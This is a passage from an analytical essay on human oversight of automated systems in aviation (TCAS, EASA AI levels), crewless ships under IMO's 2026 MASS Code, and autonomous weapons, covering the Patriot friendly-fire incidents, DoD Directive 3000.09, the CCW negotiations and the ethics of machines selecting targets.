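The rule works only if nearly every crew follows it. If nine crews in ten obey TCAS, both crews obey it in only 81% of encounters. A Swiss investigation published in 2013 described a crew who first followed TCAS and then switched to the controller's instructions. The two aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

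Under this rule, pilots still operate the controls but give up most of their discretion. This is reasonable when a crew has seconds to act and cannot know what the other crew will do.

### EASA's levels of AI

MCAS, Auto GCAS and TCAS all follow rules that engineers wrote. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now preparing requirements for AI, including systems that learn from data. It classifies AI systems into levels by how much authority people give them. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from March 2024, explains most of the levels, and EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators.

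| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Do not interact with it directly |
| 1A and 1B | Adds to what a person perceives, or helps them choose an action | Make every decision and carry it out |
| 2A and 2B | Can choose and carry out actions | Oversee it, can override it at any time and remain accountable |
| 3A | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | Monitor it from a distance and act as a safeguard |
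| 3B | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | Take no part while it operates |

Human oversight at Level 2 therefore includes operational control, although a pilot may have the power to override the system but too little time to do so. EASA tells regulators that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests they ask, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" Boeing's assumptions about the pilot's role in responding to MCAS were unrealistic by that standard.

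The amount of evidence required depends on a second scale, which measures how much harm a failure could do. Every application needs safety, security and ethics assessments. For systems that learn, the company must also provide evidence about the training data and the trained model, much as in York's AMLAS method. Users need explanations they can understand in time to act on them. EASA said in the 2024 guidance that it would at first reject machine learning in the most critical parts of aircraft, because no method was good enough to prove it safe there.

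EASA proposed its first detailed AI requirements, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 to carry the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements into aviation rules. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that certified systems may not keep learning in operation.

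Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them and that a second proposal would apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

Level 3 appears only in a non-binding draft concept paper, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June. The draft explores operations in which the person responsible is far away or absent. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft, describes two substitutes for a pilot's supervision. Under "remote oversight", a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. Under "delegated oversight", an independent technical system supervises.

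Delegated oversight could be a good safeguard, especially if the monitoring system is simple and has its own sensors. But it is closer to an automated off switch than to human oversight. If regulators count it as human oversight under the AI Act, they will repeat the confusion the York proposal caused by using the word "control".

The draft would also give credit for lives saved. A company that showed an overall safety benefit could meet an assurance requirement one level lower, except for the most catastrophic failures. This is fair in principle, because Auto GCAS would look needlessly risky to a regulator who counted only its possible failures. But a company has to estimate the benefit before it has much experience, and it has a reason to be optimistic.

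The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and warned against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It also objected to systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. This objection is strong, because a pilot cannot easily correct a machine whose mistakes are hard to recognise. But insisting that only people make decisions goes too far if it applies when the pilot is unconscious, because the aircraft then has no human decision-maker.

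### Evidence for a function that pilots cannot override

Removing an override prevents pilots from cancelling correct actions, but it also prevents them from stopping wrong ones. Let $d$ be how often the function is needed and $o$ the chance that a pilot wrongly cancels it. Let $f$ be how often it acts dangerously by mistake and $c$ the chance that a pilot would stop it in time. If each uncorrected error causes an accident, removing the override makes flying safer only when

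$$d \times o > f \times c$$

Suppose that aircraft need the function once in 100,000 flight hours and that pilots wrongly cancel it 5% of the time. Those cancellations cause five accidents in 10 million hours. If the function acts dangerously once in a million hours and pilots would stop it 80% of the time, the override prevents eight accidents over the same period and should stay. If engineers reduce the rate of dangerous actions to a tenth of that, the override prevents fewer than one accident but still causes five, so removing it saves lives.

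The possibility that a pilot will lose consciousness is no reason to remove the override, because an unconscious pilot cannot use it ($o$ is zero). A company that wants to remove it should have to show that conscious pilots often cancel correct actions and that better displays or training would not fix this.

The company would need to measure $o$ and $c$ with ordinary airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots should face the original fault and all its alarms, without knowing what is coming. For MCAS, that would have meant feeding the simulator a false sensor reading instead of just moving the stabiliser.

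Showing that $f$ is low enough is much harder. If a wrong action could destroy the aircraft, the limit of one failure in a billion flight hours applies, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. A company could start with what EASA's draft calls "shadow operations", in which the system records what it would have done but does not control the aircraft. Five hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would log 1.5 million hours. If the system made no dangerous mistakes in that year, the company could say with 95% confidence that the system makes fewer than two per million hours, an upper bound that is still 2,000 times the limit.

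When pilots cannot override an automatic function in time, other safeguards have to protect the aircraft. Independent sensors can prevent one false reading from triggering the function, and a separate computer can block commands outside a safe range. Designers can also limit how far and how often the function moves the controls, so that a mistake leaves the aircraft flyable. The manufacturer should show that each safeguard still works when the others have failed, and that pilots can still control the aircraft when they take over.

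A regulator should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw approval. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying. The Ethiopian crash came four months later. Such an instruction would not help with a function that pilots cannot override, so after a single dangerous activation the regulator should have the function switched off across the fleet, or ground the aircraft if they cannot fly safely without it.

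## Autonomous ships: the 2026 code that keeps a human master

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that sets rules for shipping, decided that every autonomous cargo ship should have a human master (captain) at all times. But the master of a crewless ship, unlike an airline pilot who has to override an automatic system, may be in an office hundreds of miles away, and can steer the ship only while a radio or satellite link works.

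The rule is in IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which took effect on 1 July. The code is not mandatory, so its provisions mostly use "should". It covers cargo ships on which software or people elsewhere do work that the crew would normally do, if the country that registers the ship finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover warships or high-speed cargo craft. Before approving a ship, the country should check that the ship is as safe as a conventional one is expected to be.

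Few ships operate without a crew yet. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* describes the *Marit*, an electric vessel built to cross the Oslofjord with nobody on board. In July 2026 it was still awaiting final approval and carried two people who could take control.

### How the code keeps a person in charge

Only one master should be responsible for a ship at a time, although several may take turns during a voyage. If anyone is on board, the master should be there too. Otherwise the master can work from a *remote operations centre*, a control room away from the ship. A master taking over from another should first have enough time to understand the ship's situation.

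Human oversight in the code includes operational control. Under section 8.7, the people in charge should be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions, and intervene or override the system. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take control. Section 10.7 adds that the software should let them take over quickly enough to minimise risk. These time requirements are an improvement on Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which does not mention time.

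The override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls, so that a frozen navigation computer cannot block it. A master ashore also needs a signal to reach the ship, so IMO asks for a connection that keeps its full capacity after any single failure.

The master exercises some control in advance. Software may plan the route, but the ship should not use the plan until the master approves it.

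The ship should also record enough data to reconstruct what happened, including automated decisions and remote operations, and keep the data for at least 30 days. That is long enough after a collision, when investigators will obviously want the data, but may be too short for a near miss on the first day of a five-week voyage.

IMO had legal reasons to keep the master. Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires a country to ensure that each ship it registers is in the charge of a qualified master. Leite Neves da Luz argues in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the convention does not require the master to command from the bridge. A master ashore could satisfy it if the control is effective. Friedman (2026) notes in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that UNCLOS treats marine pollution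 as something people cause, so a spill caused entirely by software might not count as pollution. Keeping a person in command might help avoid that result.

### Friedman's contradiction

Friedman also argues that the code contradicts itself. It defines a system as autonomous if it can determine its actions "without human intervention", yet it requires human oversight of every ship. She doubts that any function could be completely autonomous under these rules, and notes that section 8.7.2 acknowledges the tension but does not explain it.

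According to that section, "the operation of a MASS without any human interaction has limitations". The people in charge should therefore "always be able and prepared to take over" the autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task".

The definitions are compatible because a system that does not need a person to intervene can still allow it. If a ship changes course by itself to avoid a fishing boat while the master watches, the function is autonomous and the master is on the loop. The adopted definition also applies only "under specified conditions", so a ship can be autonomous in open water and under remote control near a port. Friedman, who worked from a draft, also objects that the code requires a minimum crew on board, but the final text lets the registering country assign those jobs to remote operators.

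The word "always" causes a more serious problem. Nobody ashore can take over when the link is down, or when a small boat turns across the bow a few seconds before a collision. Other parts of the code allow for this by providing for the ship to operate on its own when it loses communication. A regulator who read section 8.7.2 literally could never approve a crewless ship, because every link fails sometimes, while a regulator who read it loosely might require only that the ship have a master with a button for taking over.

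Section 8.7.2 therefore leaves the contradiction unresolved, because it gives a reason for having people ready to take over but no rule for when they cannot. A binding code should require that people be able to take over whenever the link and the time available allow it, and that the company prove the ship can cope without them otherwise.

### Losing the link in a busy strait

In place of human control, the code uses a *fallback state*, its name for a minimum risk state. Each ship has an "operational envelope" that describes what the whole ship can do and in what conditions. The envelope includes the operational design domains of the ship's separate systems. If one system leaves its domain but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the ship is only in a "degraded state". If the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers chose and tested in advance.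 If that fails, the operators turn to a contingency plan.

A crewless container ship might be travelling at 12 knots along a one-way traffic lane in a busy strait, with 18 nautical miles to go and a tanker following 2 nautical miles behind at 15 knots. The master is ashore, and the ship has two satellite links. If each link is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, the ship has no link for about 53 minutes a year.

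It is optimistic to assume that the two links fail independently, because both may depend on the same satellite network, or someone may be jamming radio signals in the strait. In August 2025 a Starlink outage left two dozen uncrewed US Navy vessels floating idle off California for almost an hour, according to a Reuters report carried by MarineLink (2026). The vessels had a single point of failure, which the code's connectivity requirement is meant to rule out.

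The ship and the control room normally exchange a signal every second. If both links fail, the ship treats the link as lost after ten signals in a row go missing, by which time it has travelled about 60 metres. A shorter limit would make it react to every brief gap, while a one-minute limit would let it travel another 300 metres before reacting. The ship should notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but with both links down it can't, so the control room must treat missing signals as an alarm.

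If the link weakens without failing completely, the master may still see the ship's position but no longer have the video needed to steer. Shahbakhsh writes in *Inside the MASS Code* that monitoring a function remotely is not the same as controlling it. A weak link might still carry a short command, such as an order to go to a waiting area, so the company should give such commands priority over everything else.

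With no link at all, the ship has three main choices.

**Stop and hold position.** If the ship needs ten minutes and one nautical mile to stop, the tanker will reach it in 12 minutes, instead of the 40 it would have taken had the ship kept its speed. An attentive officer on the tanker can steer around the ship, but may then get in the way of a third ship. A stopped ship also cannot steer, because no water is flowing over its rudder, and it drifts unless it has suitable thrusters. A tide of 2 knots would carry it onto a sandbank one nautical mile away in half an hour.

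**Anchor.** A ship must slow almost to a stop before it drops anchor, so the tanker has the same problem. Once anchored, the ship obstructs the lane, and its anchor may damage a cable or pipeline. The international collision rules say ships should avoid anchoring in such lanes as far as practicable. The code calls for an anchor that the ship can drop by itself in a fallback state, which is valuable if it is about to run aground.

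**If the ship continues,** it can follow its lane and leave the strait in 90 minutes, because its radar, cameras and engine still work. Other ships can predict what it will do. But nobody answers when they call it by radio, and nobody can correct its software if it misjudges a crossing ferry. Continuing is also dangerous if the cause of the lost link affects other equipment. Someone jamming the satellite link may be jamming satellite navigation too, so the ship needs to check its position against radar and water depth.

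If those checks agree, the ship should at first continue, perhaps a little more slowly, because many outages will end before it could have stopped. If the outage lasts, the ship should go to a waiting area outside the traffic lanes and anchor there. It should stop in the lane only if going on would be worse, for example because its radar has failed. The code allows for several fallback states, and the ship's official record should show the order in which the ship will try them.

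The code is less helpful for deciding how much danger is acceptable. A fallback state should not create an "intolerable risk", which the code defines as a risk that is "neither negligible nor tolerable". The company and the country that registers the ship have to set the numerical limit.

Meanwhile, the master cannot override anything. The master can telephone the coastguard to have other ships warned by radio, follow the ship on public tracking signals if its transmitter still works, and ask for a tug or a boarding crew, though either might take an hour or more to arrive. These steps help protect other people, but none gives the master operational control. When the link returns, the ship should keep following its fallback plan until the master has understood the situation and chosen to take over. A master who takes the helm at once, using information that is 20 minutes old, could turn the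 ship into the path of the tanker.

Events like this will not be rare once many ships are crewless. If the 53 minutes a year without a link are split into about five outages, the chance that one begins during a 90-minute passage is roughly 1 in 1,200. Fifty ships that each make the passage 200 times a year would together have eight or nine such outages a year. The company therefore needs to show that the fallback is reliable as well as feasible, and IMO states that simulation should not replace full-scale tests. The company could begin by switching off the link in quiet water with a crew on board.

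### When port is days away

In mid-ocean, a ship has plenty of room, so stopping is less likely to cause a collision. But a stopped ship tends to turn sideways to the waves and roll, which can shift its cargo in a storm, so it may be safer to keep going. A ship 1,500 nautical miles from port needs just over five days to get there at 12 knots, which is why McDermid considered ships one of the hardest cases. The engine, steering and sensors have to work for all that time with nobody on board to repair them. The code calls for machinery that can support the fallback state and tolerate the loss of the link.

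A ship that is still out of contact when it arrives should wait outside the port until a crew can board, because a large ship usually needs a pilot, tugs and people to handle its mooring lines.

Limits on where a ship may operate can prevent some of these situations. The code suggests that a company state how much traffic its ship can handle, for instance as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a planned ore carrier whose bridge would be unattended only in low-risk conditions, such as on the open ocean. People would be on the bridge in a strait, where losing the link does the most harm.

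A crewless ship needs a different rule for the strait. The registering country could require it to test both links and its fallback equipment before entering, and to wait outside if anything fails. The ship should enter only if it could complete the passage safely without a link.

### Responsibility without the means to act

The master remains responsible for the ship's safe operation throughout the outage in the strait. Leite Neves da Luz calls this kind of problem a "capability gap", in which someone has operational responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to carry it out. The link, the software, the control room and the company's procedures must all enable the master to act, because naming a master does not close the gap.

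The gap can also open while the link is working. Krogness describes control rooms in which one crew watches several ships and sees only the most important information about each. If a ship has trouble, the screens change to show it in detail, and if several have trouble at once, another crew takes over some of them. This should work if engines on two ships happen to fail around the same time, but it would not work in a network outage, because the other crew would have no link either. The code partly addresses this danger, since adding a second ship to a control room approved for one may require a new review.

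Article 98 of UNCLOS requires countries to make their ships' masters help people in danger at sea. A master ashore can do this only if the ship has suitable equipment, so the code calls for rescue equipment that works without a crew, shelter for the people rescued, and a way for them to talk to the control room. It does not specify how a ship should respond if it meets a lifeboat while its link to the control room is down.

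It is fair to hold the master responsible for approving the route and allowing the ship to enter the strait, for example if the master knew that one link was already faulty. But the master should not be blamed for a wrong turn the ship made while nobody could reach it. Because the code leaves legal liability to other laws and the master is the only person with a title, the master could easily become a moral crumple zone. Countries that register crewless ships should protect masters from this, much as the UK protects the person in the driver's seat of an approved self-driving car.

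Investigators need data from both the control room and the ship, because they can only establish what the master saw, when that information arrived, and whether a command could still have helped by comparing the two.

### The trial phase and the binding code

IMO plans to replace the voluntary code with a mandatory one, on a timetable set out in its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Countries will first gain experience with the voluntary code, and work on the mandatory code will follow in 2028. IMO expects to adopt the mandatory code by 1 July 2030, and it would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

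The timetable may slip. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept it. The committee agreed in May to hold an "experience-building phase", but the working group ran out of time to discuss how it would work. That task passed to the committee's next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). As of early December 2026, IMO therefore has no agreed plan for what countries should test or report during the phase.

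The IMO report records a view among delegations that the code does not deal sufficiently with connectivity and network governance, and that someone should analyse how much capacity ships will need. Another view was that the 2030 date should not take precedence over the quality of the rules. Leite Neves da Luz wants the trials to cover weak links, competing alerts from several ships, transfers of command between control rooms, and attempts to override a system under time pressure. Regulators may learn more from near misses and failed interventions than from a count of voyages without casualties.

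Countries will have to pool their trial results to learn much from them. Japan's current trials use four ships. If each ship loses its link five times a year and the fallback works all 20 times, Japan could be 95% confident only that the fallback fails less than about 14% of the time. With fifty ships and 250 outages a year, again without a failure, that limit would fall to about 1.2%. Even a 1.2% failure rate would be high for a busy strait, so countries should report every lost link in a common format, including those that ended without anyone noticing.

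## Weapons that react faster than a person can decide

IMO's code does not cover warships, whose crews may have far less time to react than the master of a cargo ship. A missile flying just above the waves can stay hidden below the horizon until it is about 25 km away. At 700 metres per second, it reaches the ship about 36 seconds later. Since the 1980s, armed forces have used defensive weapons that can fire at such missiles without waiting for a person to decide. These have caused fairly little controversy, and most of the debate is about weapons that would also choose people to kill without a human decision.

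### Seconds to stop a missile

Suppose the ship must hit the missile at least 5 km away. Its radar needs 5 seconds to track and identify the missile, and its interceptor needs another 5 seconds to fly out. That leaves

$$\frac{25{,}000 - 5{,}000}{700} - 5 - 5 \approx 18.6 \text{ seconds}$$

for a person to decide. An officer who needs 6 seconds to check and approve each shot can easily deal with one missile and can just manage three. If four arrive together, the officer approves the last shot too late. Human control is therefore feasible against a single missile but infeasible against a large salvo, even with the same ship and crew.

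Crews handle this by making most of the decision beforehand. They choose the area to defend and the directions an attack could come from. They define what counts as a missile by its speed, height and flight path, and decide when the weapon may fire by itself. In manual mode, a person fires each shot. In automatic mode, the weapon fires at anything that fits the definition unless someone stops it. A supervisor can switch it off between shots, and so has operational control over the weapon as a whole but often not over a particular interception.

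### The Patriot's mistakes in 2003

The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning to its base and killed both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

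In the first case, a person decided to fire. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew believed it was heading for them. In findings published in 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry said the crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

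A minute is a long time in missile defence, but the crew had little to check the computer against. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The board found that the crew were fully trained, but that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraq's actual weapons or recognising false alarms. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also very broad, because it covered types from around the world.

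The second case was closer to a machine acting alone. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes it in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, the crews kept their launchers on standby. When a false alarm indicated an approaching ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

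A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot had dealt well with real missiles, but that its operation was largely automatic and its operators were trained to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq there were nine ballistic missile attacks on areas the Patriots defended and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If a computer misidentified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. In a war with 500 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, only about one in 5,000 of the same computer's alarms would be false, so crews could sensibly trust it there but not in Iraq.

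The board recommended more involvement by operators, with new software, displays and training to make it possible. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the incidents for the US Army, went further in *Patriot Wars* (2017), arguing that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Army had treated automation as a reason to train people less, although supervising a machine takes more expertise than following its prompts. Without that expertise, automation bias leads crews to defer to the machine.

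### The Pentagon's rule

US policy on such weapons is in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The 2023 edition, which Sari (2026) cites in a study of how autonomous weapons select targets, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

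This phrase does not require operational control. American officials have said that what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, and that the judgement can be about how, when, where and why to use the weapon rather than about each shot. A commander who switches on a missile defence system for a night may therefore meet the requirement.

The directive's other requirements are more concrete. The department must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get instructions from an operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need.

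Defensive weapons like the Patriot generally do not need this senior approval. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The 2023 edition extended it to the defence of some uncrewed vehicles. The targets must be objects, not people. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review.

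The exemption makes some sense, because a review that delayed a missile defence system could lead to the deaths of soldiers the system would have protected. But it relies on the assumption that the supervisor provides some protection, and in a fast attack the supervisor may be unable to correct even one shot. The Patriot incidents also involved this kind of weapon. Senior reviewers might have questioned a definition of "missile" broad enough to include a landing Tornado. It would be better to exempt the use of such weapons in an emergency than to exempt them from the review altogether.

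Congress has since tightened its supervision. The defence acts for 2024 and 2025 require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days and to report periodically on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

### What "human judgement and control" means in Geneva

Countries have discussed a common rule on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a "rolling text" of elements for a possible agreement. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed for the weapons' use and effects to comply with international law.

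In 2025 Pakistan explained to the group what the terms "judgement" and "control" mean. *Judgement* covers the legal questions: whether a target is lawful, whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. *Control* is the ability to act on the answers by starting or stopping an attack or changing its target. It also includes limiting the weapon's area, duration and target type beforehand, so the Geneva meaning of control is wider than operational control. The term "context-appropriate" allows the mix of judgement and control to vary. A missile interceptor over open sea might need only preset limits and a supervisor, while a weapon in a town would need much closer attention.

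The December text listed measures to achieve this. Countries should limit which types of target a weapon can attack by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times. They should be able to deactivate it in time or equip it to destroy or disable itself automatically. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement, including by learning as it operates.

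According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft would have banned the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate control and judgement. The text was weaker by December 2025, describing such control only as "needed".

### The September text

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", causing loss of life, without intervention by an operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that a test based on capability is broad. In a network of sensors and launchers, a sensor might count as part of the weapon merely because it could supply a target. The Patriot would seem to qualify too, even when its operators fire every shot manually,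 because it can kill an aircraft's crew in automatic mode.

The text would prohibit little beyond what is already illegal. The rolling text's bans on attacking civilians and on weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or could never be used lawfully all repeat existing law. The most useful addition for unstoppable weapons was a ban on using one if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, which in effect demanded assurance before use. According to 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, this ban and several other safeguards disappeared in the last week.

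| Clause in earlier drafts | In the final report |
|---|---|
| "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Removed |
| Operation must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Removed |
| Limit on the number of attacks a weapon makes by itself | Removed |
| No making, buying, stockpiling or transferring of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Removed |

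Israel argued against the first of the removed clauses. It said the law requires an attacker to make a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm using the available information, but does not make a weapon's lawfulness depend on foreseeing its effects. The United States thought the clause repeated another one. Austria replied that no delegation had questioned the clause in years of talks. Israel is right that a commander cannot foresee everything in a battle, but assessing the expected harm requires predicting at least roughly what the weapon will attack.

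The dispute over predictability was similar. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. A requirement for adequate predictability, tested in stated conditions, would have met both concerns. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had supported such a requirement in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

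The change in word order moves "human" away from "control", and some delegations feared that a machine's control of itself might then be enough. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked for "human" to apply to both words. The sensible reading is still that people must exercise the control, because the report is meant to describe their role, but a treaty should make this explicit.

It is less clear what happened to the clause that stopped weapons from changing their own missions. 한겨레21 lists it among the deletions, but on the final evening Türkiye said it understood a paragraph on the subject to allow autonomous action within limits a person had already authorised. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye also said the text did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

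Türkiye's point about constant control is correct for missile defence, because constant direct control would leave the ship in the earlier example defenceless against the fourth missile. But Türkiye also maintained that the references to control and judgement set no new legal standard, which leaves each country to decide what should replace constant control.

### What countries agreed in November

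By August, more than 70 countries, including 66 parties to the treaty, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a ban. The year before, Brazil had said so on behalf of 42 countries.

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia called human control important but wanted each country to choose its form. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the United States took a similar position in the March talks, rejecting fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations. Austria warned at the September meeting that many different national interpretations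 could undermine the law.

The treaty's review conference opened on 16 November and was due to end on 20 November, but ran into Saturday. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules for these weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Under the consensus rule, one country can block an agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while acknowledging that it might fall short.

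The American and Chinese presidents had also discussed military AI in Shenzhen that month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contains this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither version specifies whether a person must approve every shot or need only have chosen the weapon's settings a week earlier.

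### Whether a machine may decide to kill

The case for human control of a car or a reactor rests on safety, so it weakens if a machine makes fewer mistakes than a person. But some opponents of autonomous weapons believe a person must make the decision to kill, even if more people die as a result.

In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, raised the possibility that letting machines decide whom to kill is inherently wrong, in which case no amount of technical competence would make it right. He wrote that machines lack both morality and mortality. On this argument, killing someone is acceptable only if somebody has considered the reasons for and against it. A machine matches sensor data to a pattern and cannot consider reasons or understand what a death is. So when a machine selects a person to kill, nobody has given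 any weight to that person's life.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser support the second step in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They imagine a soldier who joins the army because he wants to kill people of another race, but obeys every rule. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him into battle even if he killed only lawful targets. They argue that if the reasons behind a killing matter in his case, it is a problem that a machine has none. One can object that the soldier has bad reasons, whereas the machine merely has none, and that a victim may not care about the difference.

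The roboticist Ronald Arkin gives the main reply in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion. A robot feels none of these and can hold its fire until someone shoots at it, because losing a robot matters less than losing a soldier. Suppose that soldiers wrongly kill 10 people in 1,000 engagements and robots would wrongly kill 5. Insisting on soldiers would then lead to five more wrongful deaths, which would be hard to justify to the victims' families as necessary to preserve human dignity.

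I think this reply is strong if its condition holds, but nobody has shown that it does. Showing that a robot wrongly attacks people in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements would take about 3,000 error-free trials, as it would to show the same failure rate for a plant's shutdown switch. But the robot's trials could not be run on a test bench, because they would have to include people who are wounded, surrendering or carrying something that looks like a rifle. Enemies would then change their behaviour to fool the robot, and the results would no longer apply.

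Ordinary weapons pose another difficulty for the moral argument. A gunner who shells a trench does not consider each soldier in it, yet few people think artillery is wrong for this reason. Defenders of the argument can answer that the gunner at least decided to attack that trench at that moment. This does distinguish the gunner from someone who deploys a robot that will choose a person to attack later, but defenders who give this answer concede that a decision about a group can be enough.

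A requirement for a human decision also has to mean more than having a person press a button. The crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, but they relied on the computer's assessment and believed they were about to die. If the purpose is to have someone consider the life at stake, a rushed approval hardly achieves it. The argument therefore does not support putting a person in front of a screen when there is no time to decide, and where the target is a person, it supports banning the weapon.

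*ICRC's Machines should not make life and death decisions (2026)*, published on 3 December, renews the ICRC's call for a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The proposed wording is close to that of the 1997 treaty against landmines. The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships.

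This is a good line for a law, but the moral argument does not quite explain it, because tanks and warships have crews who would also die without anyone having considered them individually. The ICRC's more practical reason explains it better. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon aimed at people would not risk hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. That risk is lower when the target is a missile, which cannot surrender, or a tank, which is rarely mistaken for a civilian vehicle. Opponents might say that a ban could one day forbid a robot safer than any soldier. That is possible, but governments can amend a treaty when someone has the evidence, and weapons already sold are much harder to recall.

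### How far limits set in advance can go

Whether advance limits satisfy the moral argument depends on what the commander has decided. On the last day of the September session, the chair of the Geneva talks said that a weapon can fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon if the attackers themselves choose the specific group of targets it attacks, such as a particular formation. The weapon counts as autonomous if they choose only a category and it picks the targets within that category.

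When the target is the particular formation, someone has decided to attack those people, much as the gunner decided to shell the trench. When the target is a category such as "people carrying rifles", someone has written a description, and the machine selects the people who fit it. A system trained on riflemen might have learned to detect people with long objects, and so attack a civilian on crutches. Such a system would fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition. Even a perfect classifier would not satisfy someone who thinks a person must consider each killing.

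A commander's decision to attack also becomes less reliable as time passes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. If there is a 2% chance each hour that a vehicle has gone back to civilian use, a decision to attack it has a 98% chance of still being right after an hour, but only a $0.98^{24}$, or about 62%, chance after a day. A limit on duration therefore has moral as well as practical value, because the facts behind the decision are more likely to still be true when the attack happens.

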